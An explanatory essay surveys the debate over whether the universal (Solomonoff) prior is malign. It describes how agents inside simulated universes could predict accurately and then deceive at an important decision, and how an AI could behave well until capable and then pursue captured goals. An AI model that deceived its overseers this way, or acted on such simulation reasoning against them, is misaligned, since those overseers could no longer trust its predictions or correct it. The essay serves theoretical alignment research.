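The agents in such a universe cannot see whether anyone is using their output and will never receive a reply, so they have to infer that someone might be. They could begin by studying physics. If they find that a very short program describes their universe, they will know that their universe has a relatively large weight in some universal priors. Anyone who relies on one of those priors is therefore relying partly on what happens in their universe. This is true even if nobody runs the program on a real computer, because an ideal predictor's beliefs depend on what the program would output.

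The agents then have to work out which part of their universe is the output. A program that simulates a universe also needs a rule for reading bits from it, such as recording the state of a particular cell at regular intervals. In Xu's example, a program simulates our universe and, every hour starting in 2100, outputs a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there is not. People could control the output by moving iron, but they would gain almost nothing, because the rule takes many bits to state and so the program has very little weight.

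The agents would look for the shortest reading rules that they could still control. In the Game of Life, they might choose cells near those that were alive at the start, since these are easy to specify. They could also use many channels at once. Every extra bit in a rule halves its weight, so they might get most of the available influence by controlling a few small regions and leave the rest of their universe alone.

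A rule that starts reading at the beginning of time is no use to them, because it will have produced an enormous amount of output before they evolve. They need a rule that starts late or waits for a signal they can send. Starting late doesn't have to make the program much longer, because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions.

To get data to send, they could simulate other universes, look for civilisations that use a universal prior to make important decisions, and copy the data those civilisations give to their predictors. When they find the sealed room, they can reproduce the sensor's recording exactly. Their universe then becomes a hypothesis that fits everything the woman's colleagues have seen.

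When the recording ends, the agents write the next part. Instead of predicting her answer, they can send one that sounds like her but recommends goals they chose. Xu imagines agents using such an opportunity to get people to write a program that shares the agents' values, or even one that recreates the agents in this universe. They might then use their new position to influence predictors in further universes. Xu thinks this effect could be strong or could amount to nothing.

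### Why changing the answer adds no length

A program that predicts correctly for a while and then gives a false answer is longer than one that always predicts correctly, if a programmer has to write the false answer. Suppose the recording is a million bytes, or 8 million bits. To make an accurate program switch to a false answer after 8 million bits, the programmer has to add that number, which takes about 23 bits, and the answer itself. Even well-compressed English takes roughly one bit per letter, so a false answer of 2,000 letters adds about 2,000 bits. The universal prior would give the altered program so little weight that the woman's colleagues could ignore it.

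A program that describes the agents' universe needs none of these additions. It contains the laws of that universe, its starting state and a rule for reading the output. The agents' decision to predict accurately and then deceive follows from those laws, just as a chess program may sacrifice its queen on move 30 although nobody wrote that move into it. The wording of the false answer also follows from the laws, so a long lie doesn't require a longer program than a short one. Xu uses this to answer the objection that malign hypotheses must be more complicated than honest ones.

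The argument requires agents who would behave this way. Christiano measured this requirement in bits. If only one civilisation in 1,000 would try to influence the prior, finding one is 1,000 times less likely, which has the same effect as making the program about 10 bits longer. A civilisation might also decide at random whether to try, with a 1 per cent chance of going ahead. That would add a penalty of about 7 bits but save most of the resources it would otherwise use. Christiano thought penalties of this size were unlikely to matter much.

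The agents' hypothesis makes the same predictions as the honest one until the woman's answer, so the recording provides no evidence for favoring the honest one. Her real answer would rule out the malign hypothesis, but her colleagues planned to act on the prediction immediately, and the agents may have what they wanted by the time she answers. Because the agents can deceive a given predictor this way only once, they have a reason to behave perfectly until a decision is worth the deception.

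### The anthropic update

These steps show that malign hypotheses have some weight in the universal prior, but a vast number of other hypotheses do too. The woman's colleagues are in danger only if the malign ones have a large share of the weight left after eliminating every hypothesis that doesn't fit the recording.

The agents cannot get this share through intelligence alone, because no method of prediction does better than the universal prior over all possible sequences. But Xu points out that the agents don't want to predict all possible sequences. They have no use for influence over universes without life, for example, so they can ignore those and predict others better.

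Suppose two forecasters are guessing which of a billion possible recordings a predictor will receive. The first divides her probability equally, giving each recording one part in a billion. The second knows that only 1,000 of the recordings could affect an important decision, so he divides his probability equally among those, giving each one part in a thousand. If the predictor receives one of the 1,000, the second forecaster will have given it a million times as much probability as the first. Bayesian learning multiplies a hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, so his hypothesis gains a factor of a million relative to hers. If the predictor receives any other recording, his hypothesis is ruled out, but he cares only about the recordings that could affect an important decision.

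The agents can narrow the possibilities further by considering which of the many universal priors the predictor uses. The shortest known programs for the Game of Life take 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. Agents who live in the Game of Life would have much more weight in a prior based on the 6-byte language than in one based on the 96-byte language, so they would concentrate on civilisations that use the 6-byte language's prior.

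This gain in weight is the anthropic update. Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from facts about who or where the reasoner is. The agents reason that their output can matter only if somebody makes an important decision using a prior that favours their universe, so they act as if somebody does.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* explains that agents can take into account that somebody will feed a string to a predictor with a particular prior, but Solomonoff induction cannot do this by itself. The universal prior gives a program no extra weight for describing situations in which people use predictors.

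An honest program could, in principle, include the update as an instruction to consider only data that civilisations give to a predictor with this exact prior before an important decision. But it would then have to define the prior and an important decision, and both definitions take bits. Christiano expected a description of the prior in its own language to be much longer than a description of a simple universe with agents in it. The agents also need a definition of importance, but they can work one out themselves without adding to the length of the program that simulates them.

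### What the update is worth

Xu offers rough guesses at the size of this gain. Perhaps one universe in a million, or one in a billion, uses a prior that gives a particular group of agents a large weight. By ignoring the other universes, these agents can put a million to a billion times as much predictive effort into the ones they care about. Xu also guesses that about one decision in 1,000 is important enough to interest them, which gives them another factor of 1,000.

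These factors are easier to compare with program lengths when expressed in bits. A factor of 1,000 is about 10 bits, a million about 20 and a billion about 30. With the 10 bits for important decisions, the total gain is 30 to 40 bits, so the update gives the agents' hypothesis between a billion and a trillion times as much weight as it would otherwise have.

But the program also has to describe the agents' universe. Xu estimates how long this description would be for the Game of Life. According to a friend who writes very short programs as a hobby, the 6-byte version of the rules contains only about 4 bytes of information. Xu guesses that an 8-by-8 block of cells would be a large enough starting pattern for intelligent life. Each cell is on or off, so the pattern takes 64 bits, or 8 bytes. The reading rule takes perhaps 2 more. The total is 14 bytes, though Xu gives it as about 16 and then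 widens the estimate to between 10 and 1,000 bytes to be safe.

The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate. Xu notes that a 10-cell pattern can grow forever, and that a 12-cell pattern can copy itself in HighLife, a variant of the Game of Life. Endless growth and self-copying fall far short of intelligence, and nobody has shown that any 64-cell pattern would lead to a civilisation. The range of 10 to 1,000 bytes partly allows for this uncertainty, but it is also a guess.

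To see whether the gain is large enough, let *h* be the length in bits of the best honest program for the woman's recording. Let *a* be the number of bits needed to describe the agents' universe and the reading rule, and *g* the number they gain from the update. Suppose that the agents otherwise find it just as hard as the honest program to single out this recording from all the others they might produce. The malign hypothesis then has an effective length of

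*a* + *h* − *g*.

It beats the honest program only if *g* is larger than *a*. With Xu's figures, it never is.

| Size of the agents' universe | In bits | Shortfall after a gain of 30 to 40 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bytes (the low end of Xu's range) | 80 | 40 to 50 bits |
| 16 bytes (Xu's estimate for the Game of Life) | 128 | 88 to 98 bits |
| 1,000 bytes (the high end of Xu's range) | 8,000 | 7,960 to 7,970 bits |

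Even the smallest shortfall, 40 bits, would give the honest program about a trillion times the weight of the malign one. The 30 to 40 bits are therefore not enough by themselves to offset the bits needed to specify a universe. For the argument to work, the honest programs also have to be long, and much of their length has to consist of information that the agents can work out for themselves.

### How long the honest programs are

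Xu argues that the honest programs are very long. Before people use the universal prior for an important decision, they give the predictor a lot of data. The data must contain enough information to show that someone is using the prior, which version it is, and that the decision is important. Xu guesses that this takes at least a million bytes and concludes that every program that fits will be at least that long. Specifying a universe with agents would take no more than 1,000 of those bytes. The agents could then make up for even an 8,000-bit universe by saving just over one bit in every thousand of the honest program's 8 million.

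This step is doubtful, because a short program can produce a long recording. A million digits of pi take up about a million bytes as text, but a few lines of code can generate them. A million bytes of sensor data might similarly follow from simple laws of physics and an instruction for locating the sensor. Some of the data may also be random noise, which makes the honest program longer but doesn't help the agents, because their hypothesis has to account for the same noise. Xu admits that the estimate may rest on backward reasoning.

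The agents could save more bits on the instruction for locating the sensor. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres and is a little under 14 billion years old. Picking out one cubic metre of it takes about 268 bits, and picking out one second of its history takes about 59 more. An honest program that located the sensor this way would need about 327 bits to do so, in addition to those for describing physics and specifying how to read the sensor. A shorter description might exist, though a universe much larger than the observable part would need a longer one.

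The agents would not need coordinates to find the sensor, because they search for important decisions and the sensor is next to one. Suppose they find a trillion decisions worth influencing, in all the universes they simulate, and divide their efforts equally among them. The woman's recording gets one trillionth of their effort, which has the same effect as adding 40 bits. The malign hypothesis still needs 287 fewer bits than the honest program to locate the recording. If the agents' universe is Xu's version of the Game of Life, which takes 128 bits to specify, the malign hypothesis keeps an advantage of 159 bits and would have almost all the weight. If their universe takes 8,000 bits, the saving is far too small, and the honest program would have almost all the weight.

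The outcome therefore depends on two lengths that nobody has measured, those of the shortest program that leads to suitable agents and the shortest honest program. Xu replies that a single simple universe with interested agents could be enough, even though most universes with agents may be too complicated and most agents may have no interest in the prior. That universe only has to be simpler than the other programs that predict the recording equally well.

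Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, uses a story in her review of Xu's post to explain why location matters so much. A being wakes up inside a chalk circle with no memories. Seven wizards have summoned it to save their world, and it wants to help whoever summoned it. It soon understands the laws of that world better than they do, but those laws do not explain why it experiences the world as itself and not as a milkmaid or some water in the sea. It works out that civilisations in many simpler universes would have a reason to simulate this world from its point of view. Such a simulation would explain why it has that point of view, so it decides that the simulators are its real summoners and sets out to serve them.

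The predictor in the sealed-room case is in the same position as this being. It could not work out which bits to expect from a complete theory of physics alone, because the theory describes the whole universe and the predictor receives data from one sensor. It also needs instructions for locating that sensor's data in the universe, which Kosoy calls "bridge rules". An honest hypothesis has to include these instructions in full. The malign hypothesis needs much shorter ones, because the agents have deliberately put the sensor's data where a simple rule is enough to locate it.

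### Two points of entry into Christiano's construction

The sealed room contains a real woman, so it is clear whose answer the prediction should match. But in Christiano's construction, malign hypotheses could interfere with both the definition of the deliberator and the AI's beliefs about what the deliberator would say.

The search for H is supposed to find an emulation of the person whose brain the researchers recorded. But a program that describes a simple universe whose agents have copied the recording would match it too. If that program were shorter than every genuine emulation, it would be H. Once the definition placed it in the imagined environment with the unlimited computer, the agents could stop imitating the person and output whatever number suited them.

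The agents would need a way to receive information from the imagined environment, and a rule for this would make the program longer. This does not necessarily put them at a disadvantage, because an honest program that finds the person inside a simulation of our whole universe needs a similar rule. The person has to respond to surroundings that never existed in that universe. A program that describes only the person's brain could have simpler inputs, but it has to include all the detail that distinguishes this brain from others.

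If the search goes wrong in this way, the AI's goal is wrong from the beginning, because U would be the number the agents chose. An AI with perfect knowledge of U would serve the agents perfectly. Making the AI more intelligent or giving it more computing power would only help it serve them more reliably.

The other possibility is that the search finds a faithful emulation and U is the number its designers wanted, but the AI's predictor is wrong about U. Agents in a malign hypothesis could reproduce everything the AI has observed about the person, the laboratory and the designers' intentions, then falsely predict which actions would make U high. This is much closer to what happens to the woman's colleagues. The right answer is still well defined, and the AI could correct its mistake if it found a better way to reason about U before doing anything irreversible.

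If the shortest malign program is one bit shorter than the shortest honest one, the search picks the malign program and the honest one has no influence. A predictor using the same two programs would give the malign one two-thirds of the weight and the honest one a third, so an AI that was cautious when the programs disagreed would still have some warning.

When there are many malign programs, the predictor is more vulnerable than the search. Suppose the best honest program is 5 bits shorter than any malign one, but 320 malign programs are tied for second place. The search picks the honest program. In the predictor, each malign program has 1/32 of the honest one's weight, so together they have ten times as much. If they all support the same false answer, the predictor will give it a probability of about 91 per cent. A definition that is safe in the search could therefore still leave the AI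 with captured beliefs.

Both routes become more attractive to the agents as the decision becomes more important. Xu considers people using the universal prior to construct a utility function that would control the entire future. Agents in other universes would care a great deal about this decision, so Xu expects the function to reflect the wishes of someone in a simulated universe. It might also include some human values if civilisations can strike bargains without communicating.

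Xu's estimate of 10 bits for importance is probably too low for a case like this. It assumes the agents are interested in one decision in 1,000, but very few decisions settle the values of an AI that might control the future. If some agents care only about decisions that are one in a billion, they gain about 30 bits from ignoring the others. The whole anthropic update would then be 50 to 60 bits. This is still less than 80 bits, the fewest that any of Xu's universes requires, but the agents could win with far fewer wasted bits in the honest programs.

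An AI that learns values by observation could have the same problem even without searching for H. In a comment on the sealed-room post, Kosoy discusses inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI watches a teacher and infers which goals would explain the teacher's behaviour. If agents in a malign hypothesis can distort the AI's predictions about what the teacher will do, they can also distort the goals it infers. The agents would probably predict the teacher's behaviour correctly for a long time first, so watching for longer would not expose them.

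## Objections to the malign-hypothesis argument

Xu's post sets out the argument and answers several objections to it. Critics have since raised others. Some doubt that agents inside a hypothesis could control a prediction. Others accept that the agents could, but deny that the predictor would be making a mistake, or that anyone will ever build a predictor the agents could exploit.

### Reaching the output

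The agents can send a message only through parts of their universe they can affect. Humans would struggle to do this, because most of our universe is too far away for anything done on Earth to reach, and most simple rules for reading bits from it would read them from places that humans don't control. Agents elsewhere may have the same problem.

Christiano replies that an honest program that predicts what the woman in the sealed room will type also has to start reading at an awkward time and place. The agents' channel only has to be simple compared with the honest program's.

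The agents might also be too slow to control the output. A simple rule could read one cell of the Game of Life at every tick, and perhaps nothing built inside the game can change a cell at will that often. Xu answers that the agents could prepare the whole message and then broadcast it quickly, or settle for the simplest channel they can control. For example, reading only every thousandth tick would add about 10 bits to the program.

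Timing may be a bigger difficulty for the agents. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) credits Abram Demski with noticing that a very late moment may take many bits to specify. An arbitrary 47-digit tick number takes about 156 bits, more than the 128 bits Xu allows for the entire Game of Life universe. The agents could avoid most of this by transmitting at a round number, if their civilisation lasts that long. These difficulties lengthen the malign program, but none shows that it must be longer than the honest one.

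### Cost and conflicting aims

The agents have to simulate other civilisations to find out how they use the universal prior. They would care how much computing power this took, because they could use it for things they value directly. Xu replies that they only have to do most of this computation once and can then influence many universes. Some universes also have far more computing power than others, and agents there might find the simulations easy to run. The task would be harder if the prediction depended on exact historical details, because a rough simulation would then give the agents the wrong data.

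One of Xu's readers wondered why anyone would care about a universe with no causal connection to their own. Xu expects agents who control most of their universe to eventually act on nearly all their priorities, including minor ones. Wyeth suspects that caring about such universes is a philosophical mistake. Even if it is, the argument only requires that some civilisations make the mistake, and their rarity would lengthen the program only slightly.

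Civilisations with opposite aims might cancel each other out and, if they foresaw this, might not bother to try. Xu replies that they are unlikely to have equal influence, because 20 extra bits cut a group's weight by a factor of a million. Groups with different values may also care about different decisions. If 100 equally influential groups did want to influence the same decision, each could decide at random whether to try, and get a hundredth of the benefit on average.

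Christiano adds that the deterrent undermines itself, because if most agents gave up, anyone who still tried would gain a lot of influence. He therefore expects attempts to continue until the manipulators hold most of the weight.

Even if the malign hypotheses cancelled each other out, the predictor would barely favour the right answer. Suppose they hold 99 per cent of the weight, split equally between two answers. The honest hypothesis has the remaining 1 per cent, so the predictor gives the right answer a probability of 50.5 per cent. The woman's colleagues wouldn't be confidently misled, but they would learn almost nothing about what she will type.

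### Understanding a predictor with less computing power than it uses

The blogger nostalgebraist, whom *Malign Prior Arguments* lists as the author of *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, thinks the agents have a more basic problem. No program can compute the universal prior, so agents who live inside a program can't use it or simulate anyone else using it. At best they can study people who use a computable approximation.

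The agents' behaviour affects the universal prior, but they can't calculate how. They can work out what a practical predictor would do, but they would have little influence over it. A practical predictor has to give answers in a reasonable time, so it should favour fast programs and give almost no weight to one that simulates billions of years of cosmic history before producing anything useful.

The agents also face a loop if they simulate a universe where someone runs a predictor that considers their own program. The simulation then has to contain a copy of the agents' universe, which contains another simulation, and so on. Each level runs more slowly than the one outside it because the simulation also has to include many irrelevant stars and galaxies. If the copy runs at a thousandth of normal speed, then after a billion years the agents have seen only the first million years of their own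 history. They would therefore have to produce their output long before they could watch the predictor read it.

If the agents could work out the result of a search through all programs, people could ask the agents instead of running the search. The argument works only if manipulating a predictor takes much less computing power than running it.

A commenter replied that this is common. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how the government decides whom to trust, and exploit that, without building a duplicate government and hiring nine duplicate experts. Most problems can be solved by several algorithms that need very different amounts of computation, so the agents may find a way to predict the predictor's output with less computation. The commenter accepted that a predictor would be safe if it already made the best possible use of its computing power, because no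 hypothesis inside it could do better, though few real algorithms are that efficient.

Charlie Steiner, whose 2022 post also appears in *Malign Prior Arguments*, had already suggested a way around the loop. The agents can simulate the other universe until just before anyone first consults the predictor. They then copy the data and write whatever continuation they like, without simulating the predictor. To influence later predictions, they have to allow for every answer the predictor might have given earlier, which adds a penalty of one bit for each bit of those answers. Honest programs incur the same penalty, because they can't compute the answers either.

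Nostalgebraist doubted that approximations could be treated so casually. A calculation that leaves out only the thin layer of air next to an aeroplane's wing can be badly wrong about the forces on the wing. Similarly, the agents' approximation of a predictor might contain agents who use a cruder approximation, which contains agents who use one cruder still. Nobody knows whether the errors stay small at every level. The commenter replied that chess programs also have to model an opponent who is modelling them, and some play well even though they treat moves far enough ahead as random.

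Both sides wanted a formal model, but neither had one. The objection is valid against casual talk of agents "searching for" people who use the universal prior, since no such search is possible inside a program. But in the sealed-room case, the agents only have to simulate a woman, her colleagues and a year of history up to the first prediction, and Steiner's shortcut lets them do that. Nostalgebraist's point about speed is harder to answer, because it concerns the predictors that people might actually build.

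### Whether the predictor would be mistaken

Suppose that most minds with a certain set of observations are in simulations, and that the simulators interfere after important decisions. A good reasoner with those observations should expect interference. On this view, the simulators haven't attacked the predictor, because its expectation of interference is correct. One of Xu's readers concluded that the argument shows that reality is malign, and that the prior merely reflects this.

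Wyeth used to hold a view like this. He thought the universal prior was a correct standard of reasoning, so if it gave significant weight to simulators, people should too. He partly changed his mind after talking to several researchers at a conference, including Kosoy and Demski. He was persuaded by the point that Solomonoff induction doesn't assume a computer is running it. Before any data arrive, it gives real weight to the possibility that its observations will come from inside a star or a random cloud of dust. It assigns a low prior probability to its data coming from a sensor attached to a robot, even though anything that makes predictions in our universe has to be part of our universe.

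The predictor has to account for the fact that its data reach a decision-maker. This gives the agents a head start in locating the sensor, because they simulate only decision-makers. A human doesn't need to explain why the data reach a decision-maker, since only a thinking being could ask the question. The predictor can therefore give simulators much more weight than a sensible person with the same evidence would.

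Wyeth calls the universe with the predictor Predictoria and the one with the agents Adversaria. Replying to Wyeth's earlier criticism, Wei Dai had asked him to suppose that the two universes have the same laws of physics but different starting conditions. If Adversaria runs a trillion reconstructions of Predictoria, each might have about as much weight as the real one, and anyone in Predictoria should constantly expect the laws of physics to break down.

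Wyeth answers that the hypothesis also has to specify when the simulators intervene. If they intervene only at important moments, and those moments have short descriptions, such moments will eventually become rare because there are few short descriptions. Only about a million are shorter than 20 bits, for example. As these moments pass without interference, Predictoria should learn that it isn't in this kind of simulation. But this could take many years, during which the fear of being in one might still affect its most important decisions.

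He also lists what Adversaria would need. It must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly quickly. Its inhabitants must care a lot about other universes, have enormous computing power, and perhaps coordinate with rivals they cannot fully simulate. Predictoria should be computable and must be able to reason about Adversaria.

These requirements weaken the argument less than they seem to. Suppose that one simple universe in ten meets each of the other five requirements for Adversaria, and that meeting one doesn't affect the chance of meeting another. Then one in 100,000 meets all five, which adds about 17 bits. The agents in the earlier example had 159 bits to spare. The requirements would defeat the argument only if some requirement were impossible, or nearly so, in every universe simple enough to matter.

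Wyeth compares the malign-prior argument to telling someone that they were very unlikely to be a thinking being instead of a rock, so a thinking being who cares about them probably made the universe, and they should do what he wants. He once thought Solomonoff induction would reject this reasoning, but now thinks it would give the reasoning more weight than people should. He still guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice.'"

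His change of mind weakens the correct-belief view, but even a correct belief could harm the woman's colleagues. If they want to know what she will type in a real room, learning what simulators usually show to predictors like theirs doesn't help them.

Another of Xu's readers thought that influence from other universes might be welcome, since people who want the right values should want to learn what other civilisations value. That might be reasonable if the agents in those universes reported their moral views honestly, but they choose their output for its effects, so someone who trusted it would learn what the agents wanted people to do.

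### An argument without the universal prior

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks that most of the discussion about short programs is a distraction. He imagines a superintelligent oracle that always makes honest predictions. Aliens are demanding territory, and humans ask the oracle whether humanity's president will approve of the outcome in ten years if they go to war, and whether the president will approve if they give in.

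By ordinary reasoning, humanity would win the war and the president would be pleased. But the oracle considers that it might be in a simulation. Simulating one oracle and its observations takes little compute, so for every real decision of this importance there may be millions of simulated ones. The most likely reason to run them is to influence oracles that reason this way. The oracle concludes that the aliens' values are more common among civilisations than human values, so the simulators probably favour the aliens and will show it a disappointed president if it recommends war. It therefore predicts that giving in will turn out better.

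Nobody in this story uses the universal prior. Matolcsi says the original argument has the same structure. But his simulators win by running many simulations, while the original agents may run only one, in a place that takes very few bits to specify.

He blames the bad advice on two things, one of which is that the oracle and the humans have different evidence about simulation. Suppose the aliens are about to take over a farmer's planet, and the farmer objects that nobody would bother to simulate his life just to influence an oracle. This is a good argument from the farmer's position, but the oracle can reply that he probably doesn't exist beyond the few words it has heard from him.

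Matolcsi thinks the more important fault is that the humans asked the oracle for a probability when they should have asked which choice had better consequences overall. Suppose one real decision has a million simulated copies, so the oracle is almost certain that it is in a simulation. If the real decision affects ten billion times as much as each simulated one, it should still count 10,000 times as much as all the copies together. Matolcsi applies the same reasoning to himself. He thinks there is a decent chance that he is in a short simulation and will soon see a message in the sky thanking him for his work, but he would refuse a $100 bet on it because the money would be worth hardly anything if he won.

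A commenter on Wyeth's post goes further and suggests that a reasoner could refuse to do what simulators want, which would leave them no reason to simulate it. Another commenter replies that a reasoner needs beliefs before it can apply such a policy. The reasoner wouldn't recognize a malign hypothesis as a threat from a simulator. It might just believe that nearly every available action leads to disaster, and have no reason to suspect that somebody had planted the belief.

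Matolcsi's version shows that replacing the universal prior wouldn't necessarily remove the problem. It also avoids the doubtful guesses about how many bytes a civilisation takes, but it assumes that simulations of this kind are common. In an infinite universe, it needs some way to weigh simulated cases against real ones, since there are infinitely many of both, and the universal prior is one way to do this. Its oracle also has to work out the manipulation for itself. In Xu's version, the agents inside the hypothesis work it out, so the designers couldn't prevent the manipulation by keeping the predictor from thinking about simulations.

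### Whether an odd notion of simplicity is to blame

Xu suggests that the problem of malign hypotheses comes partly from the universal prior's strange measure of simplicity, which ignores running time. Kosoy disagrees in her review. Researchers use Solomonoff induction because it is easy to analyse, and she thinks this makes the problem falsely appear specific to it.

She names three conditions that are enough for the problem to arise. The AI prefers simple explanations. Its hypotheses are directly about its own observations, so each one needs bridge rules. And it can reason well enough about which civilisations exist in other universes and what they want, a subject she calls metacosmology. Any powerful AI needs the first condition. An AI might lack the third for now, but she warns against relying on that, because it would change as the AI became more capable. She therefore prefers to target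 the second.

A commenter found it hard to believe that metacosmology would persuade anyone. He said that no argument about distant universes would convince him to stab his family, and that he would always have some doubt about whether he should be thinking in those terms at all. Kosoy attributed the commenter's confidence to nobody knowing any metacosmology yet, and suggested he might feel differently if it explained the exact values of physical constants that no other theory could explain.

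She also pointed out that the argument's strength depends on who is considering it. The being in the chalk circle has good reason to think that someone would simulate it, while a milkmaid in the same world does not. Human scepticism is weak evidence about what an AI would conclude, because the AI is a much more attractive target for simulation. Matolcsi's farmer and oracle disagree for the same reason.

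Kosoy's review makes it harder to dismiss the problem as a quirk of one mathematical object. However, she admits that her case is informal. A predictor that favours simple explanations also doesn't automatically favour simulators by enough to matter.

In another published review of Xu's post, the reviewer objected that Solomonoff induction is guaranteed, with enough data, to predict as well as the best program in any computable world, so no hypothesis can keep sacrificing accuracy for influence. The reviewer noted that the guarantee fails when the world contains the predictor or is affected by its predictions. Christiano replied that the agents only have to deceive people on important decisions where people learn the truth too late.

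A similar exchange took place in the comments on Wyeth's post in 2025. One commenter proposed a computable version of Solomonoff induction that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. Its total error exceeds that of the best efficient program by at most a fixed number of bits. Another commenter offered about $400 for an explanation of how such a bound could rule out malign hypotheses. A malign hypothesis could do great harm within the bound, because a single deliberately false prediction adds little to the total error. If the predictor gives the false continuation a million times the weight of the true one, the first wrong bit adds only about 20 bits of error, however disastrous the resulting decision.

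### Dependence on the choice of machine

Critics can object that the universal prior isn't malign or benign in itself, because it depends on a choice of universal computer, or programming language, and the mathematics doesn't determine which choice is right. After a long run of zeros, a prior based on an ordinary programming language will probably predict another zero, but one based on a language designed to make "zeros now, ones later" simple can predict a one.

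The choice of programming language weakens the numerical case considerably. The shortest known programs for the Game of Life range from 6 to 96 bytes across languages, a difference of 720 bits. If nothing else changed, switching from the most favourable of those languages to the least would turn the agents' lead of 159 bits into a deficit of 561. But the length of the honest program would change too, and some other universe with agents might have a very short program in the new language. Showing that a prior was safe would require ruling out every such universe.

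The usual defence is that predictors based on different universal computers almost certainly come to agree as data accumulate, but this sets no limit on how long they might take to agree about a particular decision. Approximations of these predictors also may not come to agree. By Putnam's argument, every computable predictor that obeys the laws of probability gives zero probability to some sequence that a program could generate. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, in which case more evidence can increase their disagreement until it is as large as possible. So a proof that the ideal predictor was malign, or that it was safe, wouldn't by itself show the same of a particular approximation.

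### Whether it matters in practice

In his 2022 post, Steiner compared rough estimates of program lengths and found that the universal prior was particularly malign. He had expected to show the opposite, because he thought there would be too many complicated worlds to manipulate and too few simple ones to do the manipulating.

In his comparison, the honest program has to pick out one computer from all the similar ones in its universe, while the agents only have to pick it out from those that consult a universal prior. Suppose a universe contains a trillion computers of the same design. The honest program needs about 40 bits to single one out. If only one of them ever consults the prior, the agents need no bits for this step, but if all of them do, the agents need the same 40 bits and lose their advantage. On this reasoning, widespread use of the prior would protect its users, and the person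 most at risk would be the first in their universe to use it for a decision that affects everything afterwards.

Steiner still thought the result was mostly a curiosity, because nobody has a machine that can compute the universal prior. The methods people use, such as training a neural network of fixed size, are not influenced by programs they can't run. Neural networks might develop goal-directed parts, but he thinks this would happen because pursuing goals is useful for solving problems, whereas agents appear in the universal prior because a huge simulation runs until they evolve. So evidence about either process is only weak evidence about the other.

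The amount of computing power involved supports him. One of Xu's readers estimated that if every atom in the universe tested a new program every Planck time (about 5 × 10^−44 seconds), they could test roughly 10^250 programs before the universe ended, enough to cover every program up to about 830 bits long. Those programs would include a 128-bit Game of Life universe, but each test would be far too short for anything to evolve in it.

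An AI might be able to reason about the agents without running their universe. A commenter asked Steiner why this should be hard, since people can already speculate about what such agents would do. Steiner replied that agents in a universe with simple laws needn't be simple themselves, as humans show. He added that even an AI that knew what the agents wanted would struggle to work out which string of bits would bring that about. He allowed for exceptions, such as a bomb that would destroy the universe if the predictor output a 1. Most agents would then probably prefer a 0.

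Christiano also thinks the malignity of the universal prior is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. He argues that an AI whose predictor runs a hypothesis much smarter than the AI itself is using its computing power poorly, which would be a serious problem even if the hypothesis were friendly. Kosoy replied that the predictor doesn't have to run the agents, because it may only reason about them in general terms. Christiano agreed that this would be less wasteful, but it still seemed to him a roundabout way to learn about the world.

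Wyeth isn't sure whether the question is relevant to AI alignment. Matolcsi expects it not to matter in the intermediate term, partly because a truthful oracle is hard to build and dangerous to obey for more ordinary reasons. A commenter on Wyeth's post predicted that the first superintelligent systems would rely on something like common sense, as people do, and would study such puzzles thoroughly before committing to any formal way of reasoning.

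These are good reasons to doubt that current AI training methods will produce a predictor controlled by agents from the Game of Life, but weaker reasons to trust a much more capable AI that can reason in general terms about who might be simulating it. Steiner's bomb is easy to interpret because almost everyone would want the same output. A question about what goals a powerful AI should pursue is nearly as easy, since agents with almost any aims would want the answer to include their own.

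## Why a deliberation nobody observes is especially exposed

An AI that predicts U, the number that Christiano's deliberators would output, can never check its prediction against the actual result, because nobody will ever run the whole deliberation. By contrast, a weather service learns within a day whether its forecast was right, and a program that predicts text can check each guess against the next word.

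Suppose a predictor gives 1 per cent of its weight to a malign hypothesis. If the agents inside that hypothesis mislead it about tomorrow's weather, the weather it then observes will count heavily against them. But when it is forecasting U, they can describe the weather, the laboratory and the designers correctly for a thousand years and lie only about U. Because U is never observed, nothing the AI sees will ever favour the honest hypothesis over theirs.

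The AI can collect indirect evidence. It could ask the woman whose brain the researchers recorded what she thinks of a moral argument, and drop every hypothesis that predicted her answer incorrectly. This would show which hypotheses can predict her for an afternoon, but not which ones correctly predict what she would conclude after several centuries, and the agents would know that nobody can check that. The AI could also run the first week of the deliberation, but it would learn only about that week, and running it might create the people who live through it.

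Mistakes about U are also unusually harmful. A weather service that gets one daily forecast in 1,000 wrong makes a mistake about once every three years. An AI pursuing U makes a separate prediction for each of its choices, but those predictions all depend on the same picture of what the deliberators want. If that picture has a one in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong, the AI has the same chance of being wrong about nearly everything it does.

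In *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, Yudkowsky advises caution about designs in which an AI's beliefs about its surroundings could cause a catastrophe, unchecked by anything it senses directly. A real switch that the AI can sense is one such check, because an adversary might mislead the AI about who built it but cannot stop the programmers from pressing the switch. The AI cannot sense U directly, so some proposed learning rules have it consult a real person from time to time.

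### Where the AI's guesses come from

The AI may not be able to learn much about U from the definition. The hash objection, which a reader of Christiano's proposal raised in 2012, describes an extreme case in which the AI has only a hash of the brain data and so learns nothing about the person.

Christiano's definition includes the full brain data, but the reader doubted that this would help much at first. The AI would still have to turn a recording into a usable model of a person, which the reader thought implausible for an AI whose computing power was within a factor of 100 or so of what a brain emulation needs. Until the AI was much stronger, it might get little more from the recording than from the hash.

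Christiano answers that an AI unable to model people could use people's models of one another, by imitating how they reason or by asking them. The reader wondered what the AI could usefully ask, since nobody knows how to define torture formally. This problem looks less serious now that language models can discuss torture without a formal definition. But people can only tell the AI what they expect U to be, and they may be mistaken.

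If the search for H picked a malign program and nobody noticed, the designers would still sincerely tell the AI that the deliberators condemn torture. The AI would believe them and behave well until it was capable enough to work out more of U for itself. It would then discover that U rewards whatever the agents want, and start doing that instead. Because the AI's earlier good behaviour would depend on believing its designers, even years of it would not show that their definition was sound.

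The AI also needs a prior over possible worlds before it can treat what people tell it as evidence. A participant in the 2012 discussion thought this was one of the weaker parts of the scheme. An AI with a universal prior might conclude that it was in a simulation run by someone with perverse motives, and interpret the same conversations differently. Another participant suggested asking the hypothetical deliberator which prior to use. But the AI would need a prior to predict the reply, so it would have to start with a good enough prior and be able to correct it later.

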